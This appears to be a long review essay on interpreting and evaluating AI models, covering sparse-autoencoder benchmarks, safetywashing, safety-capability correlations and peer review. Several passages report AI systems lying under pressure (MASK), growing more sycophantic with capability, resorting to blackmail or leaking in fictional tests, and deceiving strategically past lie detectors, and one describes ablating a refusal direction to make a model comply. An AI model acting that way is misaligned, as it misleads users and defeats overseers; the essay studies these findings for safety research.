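*AxBench* (Wu, Arora, Potts and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting a concept in text and for steering a model towards it, using 500 concepts at each of four points inside two Gemma models. A language model gave each steered response three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score was their harmonic mean, 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), which is zero if any of the three is zero. A method therefore gets no credit for a response that talks about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question.

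| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, features chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | – | 0.914 |

LoRA and LoReFT fine-tune a model by training a small number of added parameters. Difference in means is one of the simplest interpretability methods. Researchers average the activations for text with a concept, subtract the average for text without it, and use the result as a direction for that concept. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1 in the same paper, so they had some stake in the comparison.

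Autoencoders did badly at both detection and steering. In detection, the usual version lost to a classifier that counted words and used nothing from inside the model. Choosing features with labelled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. A feature can therefore help recognise a concept without helping to control it, and researchers who measured only one of these would be misled about the other.

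Wu and colleagues attribute part of the failure to bad labels. They took their concepts from automatically generated labels for autoencoder features, and these labels often name particular words and miss more abstract ideas. If a label is wrong, steering with that feature will fail even if the feature represents something real.

Jørgensen and Hansen tested this explanation. They labelled features by matching them to the tags users gave posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and set the steering strength separately for each feature. Autoencoders then came close to LoRA on AxBench, though they still lost to prompting. But the method screens out features unlikely to affect the model's output, then keeps only the 50 most promising pairs of feature and label. So some autoencoder features steer well, and bad labels probably explain part of the earlier result, but someone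 who starts with a concept in mind may still not find a good feature for it.

Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that prompting may be an unfair baseline, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That doesn't matter to a company deciding which method to use. But someone who wants to know whether an account of a model's internal workings is true has reason to discount the comparison, because the account can be true even if a prompt steers the model better.

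### Why DeepMind cut back

Smith and colleagues found their probing results disheartening but would not have changed course because of them alone. They also cited the negative results on probing, unlearning and steering described above. The few successes with clear baselines mostly came from narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. The team reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find compelling tasks where they outperform other methods. It decided to put less effort into improving them and suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

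These results were not fully independent of one another. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also co-wrote the probing paper, and their colleague Arthur Conmy co-wrote the one on unlearning. All four studies relied mainly on Gemma models and on autoencoders from DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, although Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main results on a Llama model. A flaw in Gemma Scope could have affected all four. But DeepMind's researchers had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders and had little reason to want them to fail.

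The choice of tasks also matters. Probing, unlearning and steering all start from a concept the researcher already has in mind, and methods trained on labelled examples are strongest on such tasks. Google DeepMind still considers autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. In one project, researchers studying false answers came across features that seemed to mark whether a model had any information about a person or thing. Steering with these features could make the model invent facts, or answer "I don't know" to easy questions. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) has since reopened the question of unlearning by reporting success with a related technique.

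The tests were a good reason for putting less work into sparse autoencoders, but not for abandoning them. Better reconstruction scores could not have supported either decision. Google DeepMind says it would have struggled to reach its conclusion with any confidence without proxy tasks.

### Do measured tasks discourage breakthroughs?

In a comment on Google DeepMind's essay, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected that its way of choosing projects would steer people away from important science. He thinks researchers often make their biggest discoveries out of curiosity and can almost never predict what those discoveries will be good for. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would produce benefits within ten years.

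Rohin Shah of DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Ngo then distinguished engineering approaches to alignment from scientific ones, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He doesn't think every reduction in risk requires deep science, but he doubts that work without it is reliably beneficial. Shah pointed out that "engineering" in Ngo's sense includes much of what most people would call science. They disagree mainly about how far AI developers can reduce risk without a deep theory, and experiments on sparse autoencoders can't settle that.

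Google DeepMind's essay itself offers some support for Ngo. It describes a project in which researchers spent a month or two exploring what a chatbot's "Assistant" persona is, without a clear goal. They eventually found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent the persona, and only then applied it to measurable tasks, such as resisting jailbreaks. The essay accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if they had started with proxy tasks, but responds that this group had unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack. It recommends exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task to check the result.

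Bau (2025) answered Nanda's team in *In Defense of Curiosity*. Orgad and colleagues summarise his position as saying that nobody yet knows which interpretability techniques will lead to useful insights. They say they don't disagree, and that they want the field to track actionability without demanding it of every project. This is a reasonable answer if reviewers and funders apply the standard that loosely, but Bau's worry remains if they treat the checklist as a list of requirements.

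### Measuring understanding directly

Leo Gao of OpenAI argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should still aim to understand neural networks fully. He compares this to using a proper debugger instead of print statements. He expects future AI to differ a lot from today's models, and thinks people who know why a method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

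Gao agrees that researchers need measurable feedback, but would measure the explanation itself. Researchers could replace a feature's real activations with ones predicted from its written description, and see whether the model still performs as well. Or they could disable everything outside the circuit that supposedly produces a behaviour, and see whether the behaviour persists. Gao says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of such tests, so there is plenty of room to measure progress. These tests don't require a performance gain, and they avoid the weakness of reconstruction error alone because a description has to predict the feature's activations.

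One commenter on Gao's essay argued that full understanding is probably unattainable, because a large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Google DeepMind would still include work toward full understanding among the field's bets, but wants to judge it by what it achieves on tasks.

Google DeepMind's approach is vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score very well on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. DeepMind gives this example and tells researchers to keep looking for ways that success on the task could diverge from the real goal. That advice helps with flaws that people can find today, but much less if future systems deceive people in ways that no current model can demonstrate.

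A tool can also be useful without anyone understanding why it works. Google DeepMind concedes this about one of its favourite examples, Anthropic's use of steering in an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had a highly incomplete picture of what was happening inside the model. If the field rewards only results like these, it may come to prefer methods that raise scores over work that explains models. Interpretability researchers would then compete with prompting and fine-tuning on tasks where understanding gives them no advantage.

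Orgad and colleagues partly guard against this by also asking whether changing the components named in an explanation has the predicted effect and leaves other behaviour alone. They discuss two further objections. Some researchers regard safety as the only goal that matters and see performance gains as dual-use, meaning that they could also do harm. Orgad and colleagues reply that the field should serve human users more broadly, but this states different priorities without answering the worry about harm. Others doubt that interpretability can beat simpler methods. Orgad and colleagues concede that many lines of research lack decisive evidence that it can, but think it is too early to give up on such a young field.

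Researchers can also test their understanding without looking for a performance gain. Google DeepMind accepts as a test any prediction that could turn out false, as long as it concerns a phenomenon relevant to a safety goal. For example, researchers claimed that a model's refusals of harmful requests depend on a single direction in its activations. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply, and it does. The experiment made the model less safe but gave good evidence that the researchers understood how it refuses.

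## The case that performance framing passes off capability work as safety

Critics of performance framing worry that it gives ordinary capability research the standing and funding of safety research. They argue that if a safety score rises whenever models become more capable, companies will raise it anyway as they compete for customers, so safety researchers who work on it waste their time. Those researchers may also do harm by making dangerous capabilities arrive sooner.

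The complaint that this work is redundant partly conflicts with the complaint that it speeds up AI. If companies were about to find an improvement anyway, a safety researcher who publishes it brings it forward only a little. If they weren't, the work wasn't redundant, but it may have sped up AI a lot. People still disagree about which case describes RLHF.

A paper can use performance framing without misleading readers if it measures safety and performance separately and reports both. The risk of safetywashing is greatest when a paper uses a single score for both, because readers can't tell which one improved.

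### From greenwashing to a standard for safety research

The word "safetywashing" comes from "greenwashing", which means misleadingly presenting a company or product as good for the environment. By 2022, people on AI safety forums were using "safetywashing" to describe organisations that exaggerated how much their work helped safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applies the word, without implying deceit, to any technique that people mistake for safety research even though it improves safety no more than it improves a model's other properties.

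Ren and colleagues describe three ways safetywashing happens. People assume that anything a safety team or a famous safety researcher publishes is about safety, companies try to look responsible by reporting scores that track capability, and researchers present capability work as safety work to win grants. They don't measure how common each is. *Safety Washing*, a later paper at ICML 2026, uses the term differently, for evaluations that systematically overestimate how safe language models are.

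Dan Hendrycks, who had the idea for the 2024 study, had already proposed a standard for safety research. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) imagine a researcher who wants to improve model A's score on some safety metric. Models B and C both score better, but only C is also more capable than A. Hendrycks and Mazeika call C's extra capability a "capabilities externality". They consider C's overall effect on safety unclear, since a more intelligent system might avoid more accidents but might also do more damage.

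Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask researchers to measure how a method affects both safety and general capabilities, and to show that it improves safety relative to capabilities. They say more cautious researchers should aim for no capability gain at all. Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems don't require such models, and that the rest of the field will advance capabilities anyway.

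Like defenders of performance framing, they want safety features to reduce capability less. They encourage researchers to work on this so that future developers will include more of these features. This is Christiano's aim of reducing the alignment tax.

Ranking methods by this ratio can give odd results. In an invented example, one method adds 2 units of safety and no capability, while another adds 10 units of safety and 1 of capability. The first method ranks higher by ratio, however small its safety benefit, because it adds no capability. If we instead subtract k units of safety for each unit of capability, the second method scores higher if k is below 8. The choice therefore depends on how much harm a unit of capability does, which nobody has measured. Safety and capability also lack a common unit.

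### How to measure whether a safety score follows capability

Ren and colleagues wanted to know which safety benchmarks improve simply because models become more capable. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on many capability benchmarks in a table, B, with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. They used 12 benchmarks for language models, including MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.
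2. Standardise each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark doesn't count for more merely because its scores are more spread out.
3. Find the first principal component, PC₁, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. Model i's capability score is (B · PC₁)ᵢ.
4. Score the same models on a safety benchmark, reversing the scale where necessary so that higher means safer. Then calculate the Spearman correlation between the safety scores and the capability scores.

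A Spearman correlation compares rankings. It is 1 if both scores put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are exactly opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated. If no models tie,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Take five imaginary models and two safety tests:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
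|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank on a truthfulness test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Rank on a jailbreak test | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

On the truthfulness test, only models D and E swap places. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, and the capability ranking predicts the safety ranking almost perfectly. On the jailbreak test, the squared differences add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/120 = 0.3, and the capability ranking is a poor predictor of which model is safer.

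Ren and colleagues ran the analysis separately on 27 base models and on 26 chat models, which had been further trained to act as assistants. The first principal component captured 78.3% of the variance in capability scores among the base models and 70.8% among the chat models. They also correlated the safety scores with the amount of computing used to train each model, and got similar results for many benchmarks.

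Newer data support the idea that one number captures much of what capability benchmarks measure. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that the first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance in scores among recent frontier models. But *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that if a benchmark's wording or required answer format distorts its scores, a capability estimate based on principal components includes that distortion. A latent factor model has a separate error term, so it can separate the distortion from capability.

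### Which safety benchmarks followed capability

Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 among the chat models. About half of the safety benchmarks turned out to be closely tied to capability. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
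|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Better answers about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Better recognition of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Fewer common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Better answers in conversations | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Better answers to graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | People prefer the model's answers | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Less discrimination in decisions about people | 0.33 |
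| Human-written jailbreaks | More resistance to attacks | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Less reliance on stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Less harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Less repetition of the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Less knowledge useful for making weapons | −0.89 |

The results support the critics' case most strongly for benchmarks that test what a model knows. A company could raise its ETHICS score by training a larger model and then announce progress on machine ethics, even though a model that recognises an act as wrong may still do it. In tests of how models behave, by contrast, more capable models were more sycophantic, so nobody could expect ordinary progress to fix that problem. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction between knowledge and behaviour but warn against relying on it without measuring.

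They also give an example of a company using an unsuitable benchmark. Some questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, contain all the information needed to answer them correctly. The test's creators included these to compare with the ambiguous questions, where a model might fall back on stereotypes. Scores on the unambiguous questions correlated with capability at 0.77, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a safety metric for its Gemma models.

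The case against scalable oversight is weaker. Ren and colleagues conclude from results on GPQA and QuALITY that many oversight methods are repackaged ways of improving capabilities. But researchers chose these tests partly because the questions are hard for people to judge. An oversight experiment can measure how much a method helps a person, or a weaker model, recognise the right answer. A high correlation between GPQA scores and capability shows that a model's own accuracy is a poor measure of oversight, not that the oversight method failed or only made the model more capable.

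The correlation also depends on the metric. When models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA, it was 0.33 for truthfulness alone but 0.73 for truthfulness multiplied by informativeness. Only the combined score penalises a model for answering "I have no comment", which is truthful but uninformative.

### Studies since 2024

Hendrycks and Mazeika divided truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty, and advised safety researchers to work on the last two. Some of the best evidence for the critics' view comes from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures honesty separately from accuracy. It finds out what a model believes, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest, with a correlation of about −0.60 between compute and honesty. A test that combined accuracy and honesty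 could have shown truthfulness improving while models became more willing to lie.

Other studies of behaviour also find that capability doesn't reliably make models safer, but they don't find that it makes them less safe. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily AI agents use harmful tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and Chatbot Arena ratings.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) tested whether models would resort to blackmail or leaking information in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, the more capable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. In an expanded test of 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16, and it was close to zero among models from the same developer.

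Wang and colleagues also show that results from a small set of models can easily be misleading. They compared two safety tests, one measuring how well models recognised harmless behaviour by other agents and the other how far models went along with harmful tasks. Across seven models, the scores had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had correlations of at least 0.5 in either direction.

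The 2024 results also warrant caution. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, but these came from only eight developers, and eight were different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5. Models from one developer share much of their training data and methods, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models.

Wang and colleagues confirmed that the link with capability depends on the metric. On R-Judge, which asks models to spot unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did, one measure of overall accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, while the share of harmless records that a model correctly called harmless had a correlation of only 0.16. A program that labelled every record unsafe would get 0.69 on the benchmark's headline score, higher than five of the 21 models. A safety score can therefore be a bad measure for reasons unrelated to capability, and Ren and colleagues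 themselves say that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Across all 100 model-language pairs, higher MMLU scores were associated with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47). After the researchers removed the averages for each model and each language, the correlation shrank to −0.03. A model was not noticeably safer in the languages where it was unusually capable. This shows that a correlation in pooled data can disappear once other differences are removed, but it doesn't contradict Ren and colleagues, who compared whole models.

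### What a correlation across models can't show

A correlation across models doesn't show what a particular intervention does to one model. Ren and colleagues' results on calibration are a good example. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Across chat models, better Brier scores on MMLU had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy.

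Suppose a model is right 60% of the time but always claims to be 90% sure. Its Brier score is

0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.33.

A researcher then trains the model to say that it is 60% sure, and its score improves to 0.24. The model still gets the same number of answers right, so the whole gain comes from better calibration. If the researcher had instead made the model 90% accurate and left its confidence at 90%, the score would have improved to 0.09. A gain on this metric can come from better calibration or higher accuracy, and no one can tell from the correlation of 0.96 which of them produced a particular gain.

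A fairer test would compare an intervention with the gain that capability alone predicts:

extra safety gain = ΔS − b × ΔC

Here ΔS is the change in the safety score, ΔC is the change in the capability score, and b is how much the safety score usually rises for each unit of capability. If b is 4, a method that raises safety by 8 and capability by 2 only matches the usual trend. If it raised capability by only 0.5, its safety gain would exceed the trend by 6. Most papers that use performance framing could report these numbers, since they already measure performance.

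Estimating b is difficult because more capable models also differ in other ways. A developer that can afford more computing may also do more safety training, which would make capability look more helpful than it is. The base models offer a partial check, since they haven't had the later training. Their results were often similar to those of the chat models, with correlations of 0.70 for TruthfulQA and −0.66 for sycophancy. But for resistance to human-written jailbreaks, the correlation was −0.79 among base models and −0.31 among chat models. That fits the idea that safety training weakens the link between capability and harm, in which case b depends on what developers do.

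Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model, but they reply that a rule to hold the model fixed rarely lasts. Early research on whether image classifiers could cope with corrupted images used metrics that controlled for capability, and later work drifted away from them. Once a metric becomes popular, developers will be under strong pressure to improve their scores in the easiest way. Ren and colleagues would therefore build the control into the benchmark, for instance by measuring calibration error directly. Among chat models, calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy.

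This is a good argument about which benchmarks a field should adopt, but it isn't a reason to dismiss a careful experiment on a fixed model. The study also compared benchmarks, not individual safety methods, so it doesn't show how often researchers who use performance framing are making ordinary capability gains.

Some capability gains reduce harm. An AI agent that understands instructions better is less likely to delete the wrong files, and Ren and colleagues agree that more capable systems cause fewer random accidents. But they point out that overall risk can rise, because more capable models could do more to help someone build a weapon. The WMDP results support this only in part. The test measures what a model knows, so a negative correlation between capability and measured safety is almost inevitable. The harm also depends on whether the model refuses to share its knowledge and who can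 get around its refusals.

A high correlation also doesn't show that safety researchers can leave a problem to others. Spearman correlations use only the order of the models. If five models of increasing capability scored 51%, 52%, 53%, 54% and 55% on a safety test, the correlation would be 1, but waiting for more capable models would be a poor way to reach 99%. Ren and colleagues partly allow for this by saying that a benchmark is prone to safetywashing when scores also rise steeply with capability. Even when scores do rise steeply, a company might deploy a model before the problem has shrunk enough.

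In the version published at NeurIPS, Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers prioritise metrics that don't closely follow scale. They also want every new safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability. This would take little effort and would help readers judge performance claims, but correlations can change, so researchers would have to keep updating them. Two older tests of robustness to misleading inputs, ANLI for language and ImageNet-A for images, may once have measured something distinct from general performance, but scores on both now closely follow it.

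The three views of performance framing rest on different assumptions about whether reviewers reward performance gains and whether a method's safety properties last when companies adopt it. They also differ on whether these rewards lead researchers only to describe the same methods differently, or to abandon methods that make models safer without improving performance.

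## Do reviewers reward performance gains?

Critics of peer review in machine learning often complain that reviewers want higher performance scores. Interpretability researchers have nearly the opposite complaint about their own field, that reviewers accept clever new methods without asking what use they are. Both complaints could be true, because reviewers may expect a paper that proposes a method to beat other methods, but expect a paper that explains a model to teach them something new. Few people have measured what reviewers do, though, and much of the evidence comes from researchers' own experience.

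### The complaint that reviewers want higher scores

Rogers and Augenstein (2020), in *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, explain how a preference for performance gains could arise. (NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of AI that deals with human language.) Conferences ask reviewers to rank very different papers, such as one presenting a new dataset and one presenting a new algorithm, without clear criteria for comparing them. Reviewers are unpaid and have only a few hours for each paper. They therefore fall back on shortcuts, and one of the easiest is to check whether a paper beats the state of the art.

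Rogers and Augenstein agree that a paper proposing a method should show a significant improvement, but say the improvement could be in efficiency or interpretability instead of accuracy. They also say reviewers are biased against unfamiliar ideas because a paper is easier to judge when it has clear predecessors and a table of scores. If they are right, a safety method with an unusual goal is at a particular disadvantage, since it may have neither. Its inventors could use performance framing to make it easier to judge, by adding a familiar benchmark on which it does well.

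Rogers and Augenstein argue mainly from experience, but they do give figures for a related shortcut, in which reviewers judge a paper by whether they can see an obvious way to improve it. Short papers contain fewer experiments, so reviewers can more easily find something missing. In 2020, three language conferences each had an acceptance rate about eight percentage points lower for short papers than for long ones. EMNLP, for example, accepted 16.7% of short papers and 24.6% of long ones. But short papers may also have been weaker on average, which could explain some or all of the gap.

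Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, make a similar complaint about machine learning as a whole and call on the field to publish more negative results. They define a negative result as one that fails to show that a method predicts significantly better than existing methods on relevant problems. By this definition, a method that made a model much easier to inspect but left its accuracy unchanged would produce a negative result.

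Karl and colleagues don't accuse reviewers of ignoring the guidelines, but think they use performance as a stand-in for significance and novelty because it can be measured and the other two are hard to judge. Researchers who expect this may quickly abandon a method that doesn't beat the state of the art. Karl and colleagues disclose that some of their own papers were rejected for uncompetitive results, but they have no figures on how often this happens to others. They also concede that the average paper with a performance gain is probably more impactful than the average one without. Reviewers who favour gains may therefore be relying on a real but noisy signal.

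Karl and colleagues believe it is easier to publish a flaw in an existing method than a new method that fails to beat the state of the art. One case they cite is the discovery of adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that cause a neural network to misclassify them. This safety finding improved nobody's score, but it started a large field of research. So if reviewers do demand gains, they may demand them mainly from people who propose new methods.

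### What influential papers have in common

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) is a more systematic study of successful papers, covering the 100 most cited from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper and, in more than 3,500 sentences, noted every quality that the papers' authors treated as desirable.

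Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. Only 15% of the papers justified, even to some extent, how the project would meet a need in society, and 98% didn't mention any possible harm. The team looked specifically for ethical values such as autonomy, justice and respect for persons, and found none of these three in any paper. So a safety researcher would have found very few influential papers to imitate that justified a method by the harm it prevents.

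The ranking of these values is more reliable than the exact percentages. Two people independently annotated 40% of the papers. They agreed 87% of the time, but their agreement on which values a given paper expressed was only moderate when adjusted for chance.

Birhane and colleagues argue that authors write to win the approval of reviewers, so published papers reveal what authors think reviewers value. That is plausible, but authors could be mistaken. The sample also contains no rejected papers, so it can't show whether reviewers treated papers that stressed performance any better than the rest. Two imaginary conferences, each with 1,000 submissions, illustrate the problem:

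| | Submissions that stress performance | Accepted | Other submissions | Accepted | Share of accepted papers that stress performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers are indifferent | 960 | 240 (25%) | 40 | 10 (25%) | 96% |
| Reviewers strongly favour performance | 800 | 240 (30%) | 200 | 10 (5%) | 96% |

Someone who saw only the accepted papers couldn't tell the two conferences apart. The real sample is even harder to interpret, because Birhane and colleagues chose papers by their citations, which depend on what readers wanted after publication. A paper can also treat performance as desirable without reporting a gain. It might report only that a method performs about as well as one that needs more resources.

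*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extended this kind of analysis to compare the values researchers express in different parts of computer science, but left for future work the question of whether those values correlate with citations or funding. A study of reviewers would also have to include rejected papers.

### The opposite complaint in interpretability

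Orgad and colleagues think interpretability researchers face different incentives from researchers in mainstream machine learning, where a new method must show gains on established benchmarks. They say reviewers can accept an interpretability paper purely because its method is new, without any demonstration that people can use it, and may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Researchers then have little reason to spend time on applications. Orgad and colleagues therefore agree with Karl and colleagues' complaint about mainstream machine learning, and disagree only with anyone who extends it to interpretability.

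The reviews of Rogers and Augenstein's own paper fit this account. The anonymous reviewers objected that it proposed nothing new. Rogers and Augenstein replied that the field already had plenty of ideas for improving peer review but lacked people to carry them out, and that researchers tend to value only new ideas. This reply is compatible with their claim that reviewers are biased against novelty if reviewers most like new variations on something familiar.

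Orgad and colleagues also argue this point without acceptance data. Their closest evidence is that 21.8% of workshop submissions had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable. If anything, this shows that some reviewers object when a paper has no clear use. But the workshop was about practical use, so its reviewers had an unusually strong reason to object.

The figure is also a share of submissions, not reviews. Assuming three reviewers per submission, the share of reviews with this criticism could be anywhere from 7.3%, if one reviewer objected each time, to 21.8%, if all three did. The figure doesn't show whether the criticism affected acceptance, either. And a reviewer who wants a paper to be actionable isn't necessarily asking for better performance. For example, a paper that helps a hospital decide when to distrust a model's diagnosis is actionable without changing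 the model.

### What happens to interpretability papers after publication

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, measured how interpretability and analysis research affects the rest of NLP. They included any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of language systems, so many of the papers study how models behave rather than what happens inside them. They started with every paper published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences. They then added every paper that cited these or was cited by them, which produced a network of 185,384 papers, and used a classifier to estimate the topic of each added paper.

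Most citations to interpretability and analysis papers came from outside the subfield. A random 2023 paper in the subfield had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from that year. The two conferences published 90 interpretability and analysis papers in 2020 and 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track that had existed since 2020. That growth seems unlikely if reviewers insisted on performance gains from every paper. But submissions may have grown even faster, so the figures don't show that these papers were easy to publish.

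The team also surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61% of whom didn't work on interpretability or analysis. Of those outsiders, 60% said such research gave them ideas, and 65% said it changed how they thought about what models can do. Most respondents thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower but still possible without this work. The people who knew the work best rated its effect on progress lower than others did. PhD students made up 41.3% of the sample, and only one respondent worked in industry without being a researcher, so the survey is weak evidence of what companies value.

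When Mosbach and colleagues asked what was missing from the research, a quarter of those who answered mentioned a lack of unified understanding. The next most common concerns were that the work was not useful in practice, did not improve models and was not actionable. But several respondents objected to judging the research by its impact at all. Some criticised definitions of progress that focus on performance, and one said understanding models was what made the field a science.

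To find out how the research influences other work, the team annotated 556 papers: the 50 most cited interpretability and analysis papers, the 50 most cited papers on other subjects, and 456 papers on other subjects that drew heavily on one of the ten most cited interpretability and analysis papers. More than a third of those 456 papers proposed new methods, so insights about models do lead people to build things. For instance, researchers have read analyses of how models use examples in their prompts and then designed new ways of providing those examples.

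The results for the 50 most cited outside papers were less encouraging. Twenty-two drew heavily on at least one interpretability or analysis paper, according to labels from the search engine Semantic Scholar. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that highly influential outside work cites findings from interpretability but is probably not driven by them. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Twenty-two is a large minority, and it is hard to say whether it is low without the same figure for other subfields. The study also left out NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, as well as the online forums where a lot of safety-related interpretability research appears.

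Citations reflect what readers do, which may differ from what reviewers want. Still, the study shows that researchers can publish and be widely read without improving a model. The most cited outside papers were mostly about popular datasets, models and methods, so a safety researcher who wants to change how other people build models may have reason to offer them a better-performing method even if no reviewer demands one.

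### What conferences tell reviewers

Conference organisers now discourage reviewers from judging papers simply by whether they beat the state of the art (SOTA). ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for ACL and several related conferences, lists common reviewer comments that don't always identify a real weakness. One is that the results don't surpass SOTA. The guidelines state that SOTA results are "neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution", and that a paper can instead improve efficiency, interpretability or fairness. Lacking the best score isn't a problem if the paper doesn't claim to have it. The list also discourages marking a paper down for negative results or a simple method.

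ICLR's rule against rejecting a paper merely for missing the state of the art rests on similar reasoning, since ICLR values any paper that convincingly demonstrates "new, relevant, impactful knowledge". NeurIPS is more specific about different kinds of paper. A theory paper need not outperform the best applied methods, and better efficiency or fairness can make a general paper original. A negative result, however, must run counter to a widely held view and come with an analysis of why it happened. A team whose safety method worked no better than expected, for unsurprising reasons, would therefore struggle to publish it there.

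These rules are indirect evidence that some reviewers reward performance. ACL Rolling Review drew its list from past conferences, and probably wouldn't have included the comment about the state of the art if reviewers never made it. The list doesn't show how often they make it. Since October 2024, ACL Rolling Review has let authors report common problems with their reviews to the area chair, and counts of those reports would be useful evidence.

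Rules may also change reviewers' behaviour less than organisers hope. EMNLP had already warned reviewers about most of these shortcuts in 2020, but Rogers and Augenstein doubted that this would be enough. They cited a 2013 conference whose organisers wanted to select exciting but imperfect papers and told reviewers how to combine their ratings for each criterion into an overall recommendation. The reviewers often ignored these instructions.

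### A fair comparison or a higher score

A reviewer who asks for another baseline may only want a fair comparison to check whether a claim is true. Such a reviewer would be satisfied by a careful experiment even if the new method lost. A reviewer who would accept only a win is asking for a higher score.

Suppose a team claims that steering works better than prompting at making a model more honest. A reviewer can fairly ask the team to test a carefully written prompt, because the claim depends on that comparison. The prompt works better on ordinary questions, but steering works better when users press the model to lie, so the team narrows its claim to those cases. A reviewer who still rejects the paper because the prompt scored higher overall is rewarding performance. If the team had claimed only to have found how the model represents honesty, the comparison with prompting would have had little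 bearing on the claim.

Conference guidelines make roughly this distinction. ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers to name the methods they want a paper to include, and to treat extra experiments as optional unless the paper's claim depends on them. It considers a comparison with a closed commercial model reasonable only if the comparison bears directly on the claim. ICLR lets reviewers ask for limited experiments that test existing results more thoroughly, and doesn't expect authors to compare their method with work published in the two months before the deadline.

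ICLR's guide includes a sample review that recommends rejection as an example of good reviewing. The paper proposed a change to a way of training AI systems by trial and error. The reviewer objected that the comparison with other methods was unfair, because they were all given the same step size, a setting that controls how quickly a system learns, and the chosen value might have suited the paper's own method best.

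The reviewer also pointed out that DQN, an existing method, did better than the new one on the video game Pong. DQN's standard settings were designed for games like Pong, and it lost only on two other tasks, so the reviewer thought the authors might not have tuned it properly for those two. The new method's weak score on Pong therefore gave the reviewer a reason to doubt the evidence as well as the method.

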